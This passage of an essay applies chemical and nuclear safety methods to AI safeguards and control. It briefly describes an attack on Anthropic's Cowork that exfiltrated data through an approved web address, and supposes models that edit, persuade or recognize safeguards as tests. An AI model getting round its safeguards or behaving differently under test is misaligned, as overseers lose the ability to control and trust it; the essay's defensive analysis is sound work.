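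Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. Engineers should work out which limits the system must stay within, who or what enforces each limit, and what information the enforcer needs. This approach fits some AI incidents better than the Swiss cheese model does. Anthropic writes of the attack on Cowork that "The sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated." The company had thought of its list of approved addresses as a filter on destinations, but approving an address also allowed every function available there, including uploads to a stranger's account. Testing whether the filter blocked unapproved addresses would not have revealed this problem.

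Leveson's approach produces safety requirements instead of a probability, so a company can't use it alone to decide whether a fourth layer is worth $1 million a year. The company still needs failure rates for that decision, but Leveson objects that those rates leave out accidents caused by interactions between parts that are working correctly.

### What carries over to AI

The search for common causes of failure carries over well, since AI systems have many of them. OpenAI's incident report on the Hugging Face break-in concludes that the controls that prevent, detect and limit an attack must be robust and independent of one another, as a nuclear regulator would. The chemical industry's conditions for an independent layer also still make sense, including that it be independent of whatever started the accident. For AI, that has to include the model itself, so a safeguard that the model can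 edit, persuade or recognize as a test doesn't fully qualify.

The standard tenfold reduction in risk credited to a qualifying layer doesn't carry over to AI, because it is based on a long record with similar equipment. An AI developer has to measure the reduction again for each new model and setting, against an attacker who gets many attempts and can adapt to all the layers together. The result is more useful as a measure of the effort a skilled attacker needs, such as attempts or hours, than as a single failure rate.

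Chemical engineers have another method that needs no failure rate, which is to store less of a toxic chemical so that less can escape, whichever safeguards fail. The British engineer Trevor Kletz summed it up in 1978 as "What you don't have, can't leak". Anthropic makes a similar point about databases. An agent that can only read a database is safe to use much more widely than one that can change a live system, because it can't delete or corrupt the records however badly it behaves.
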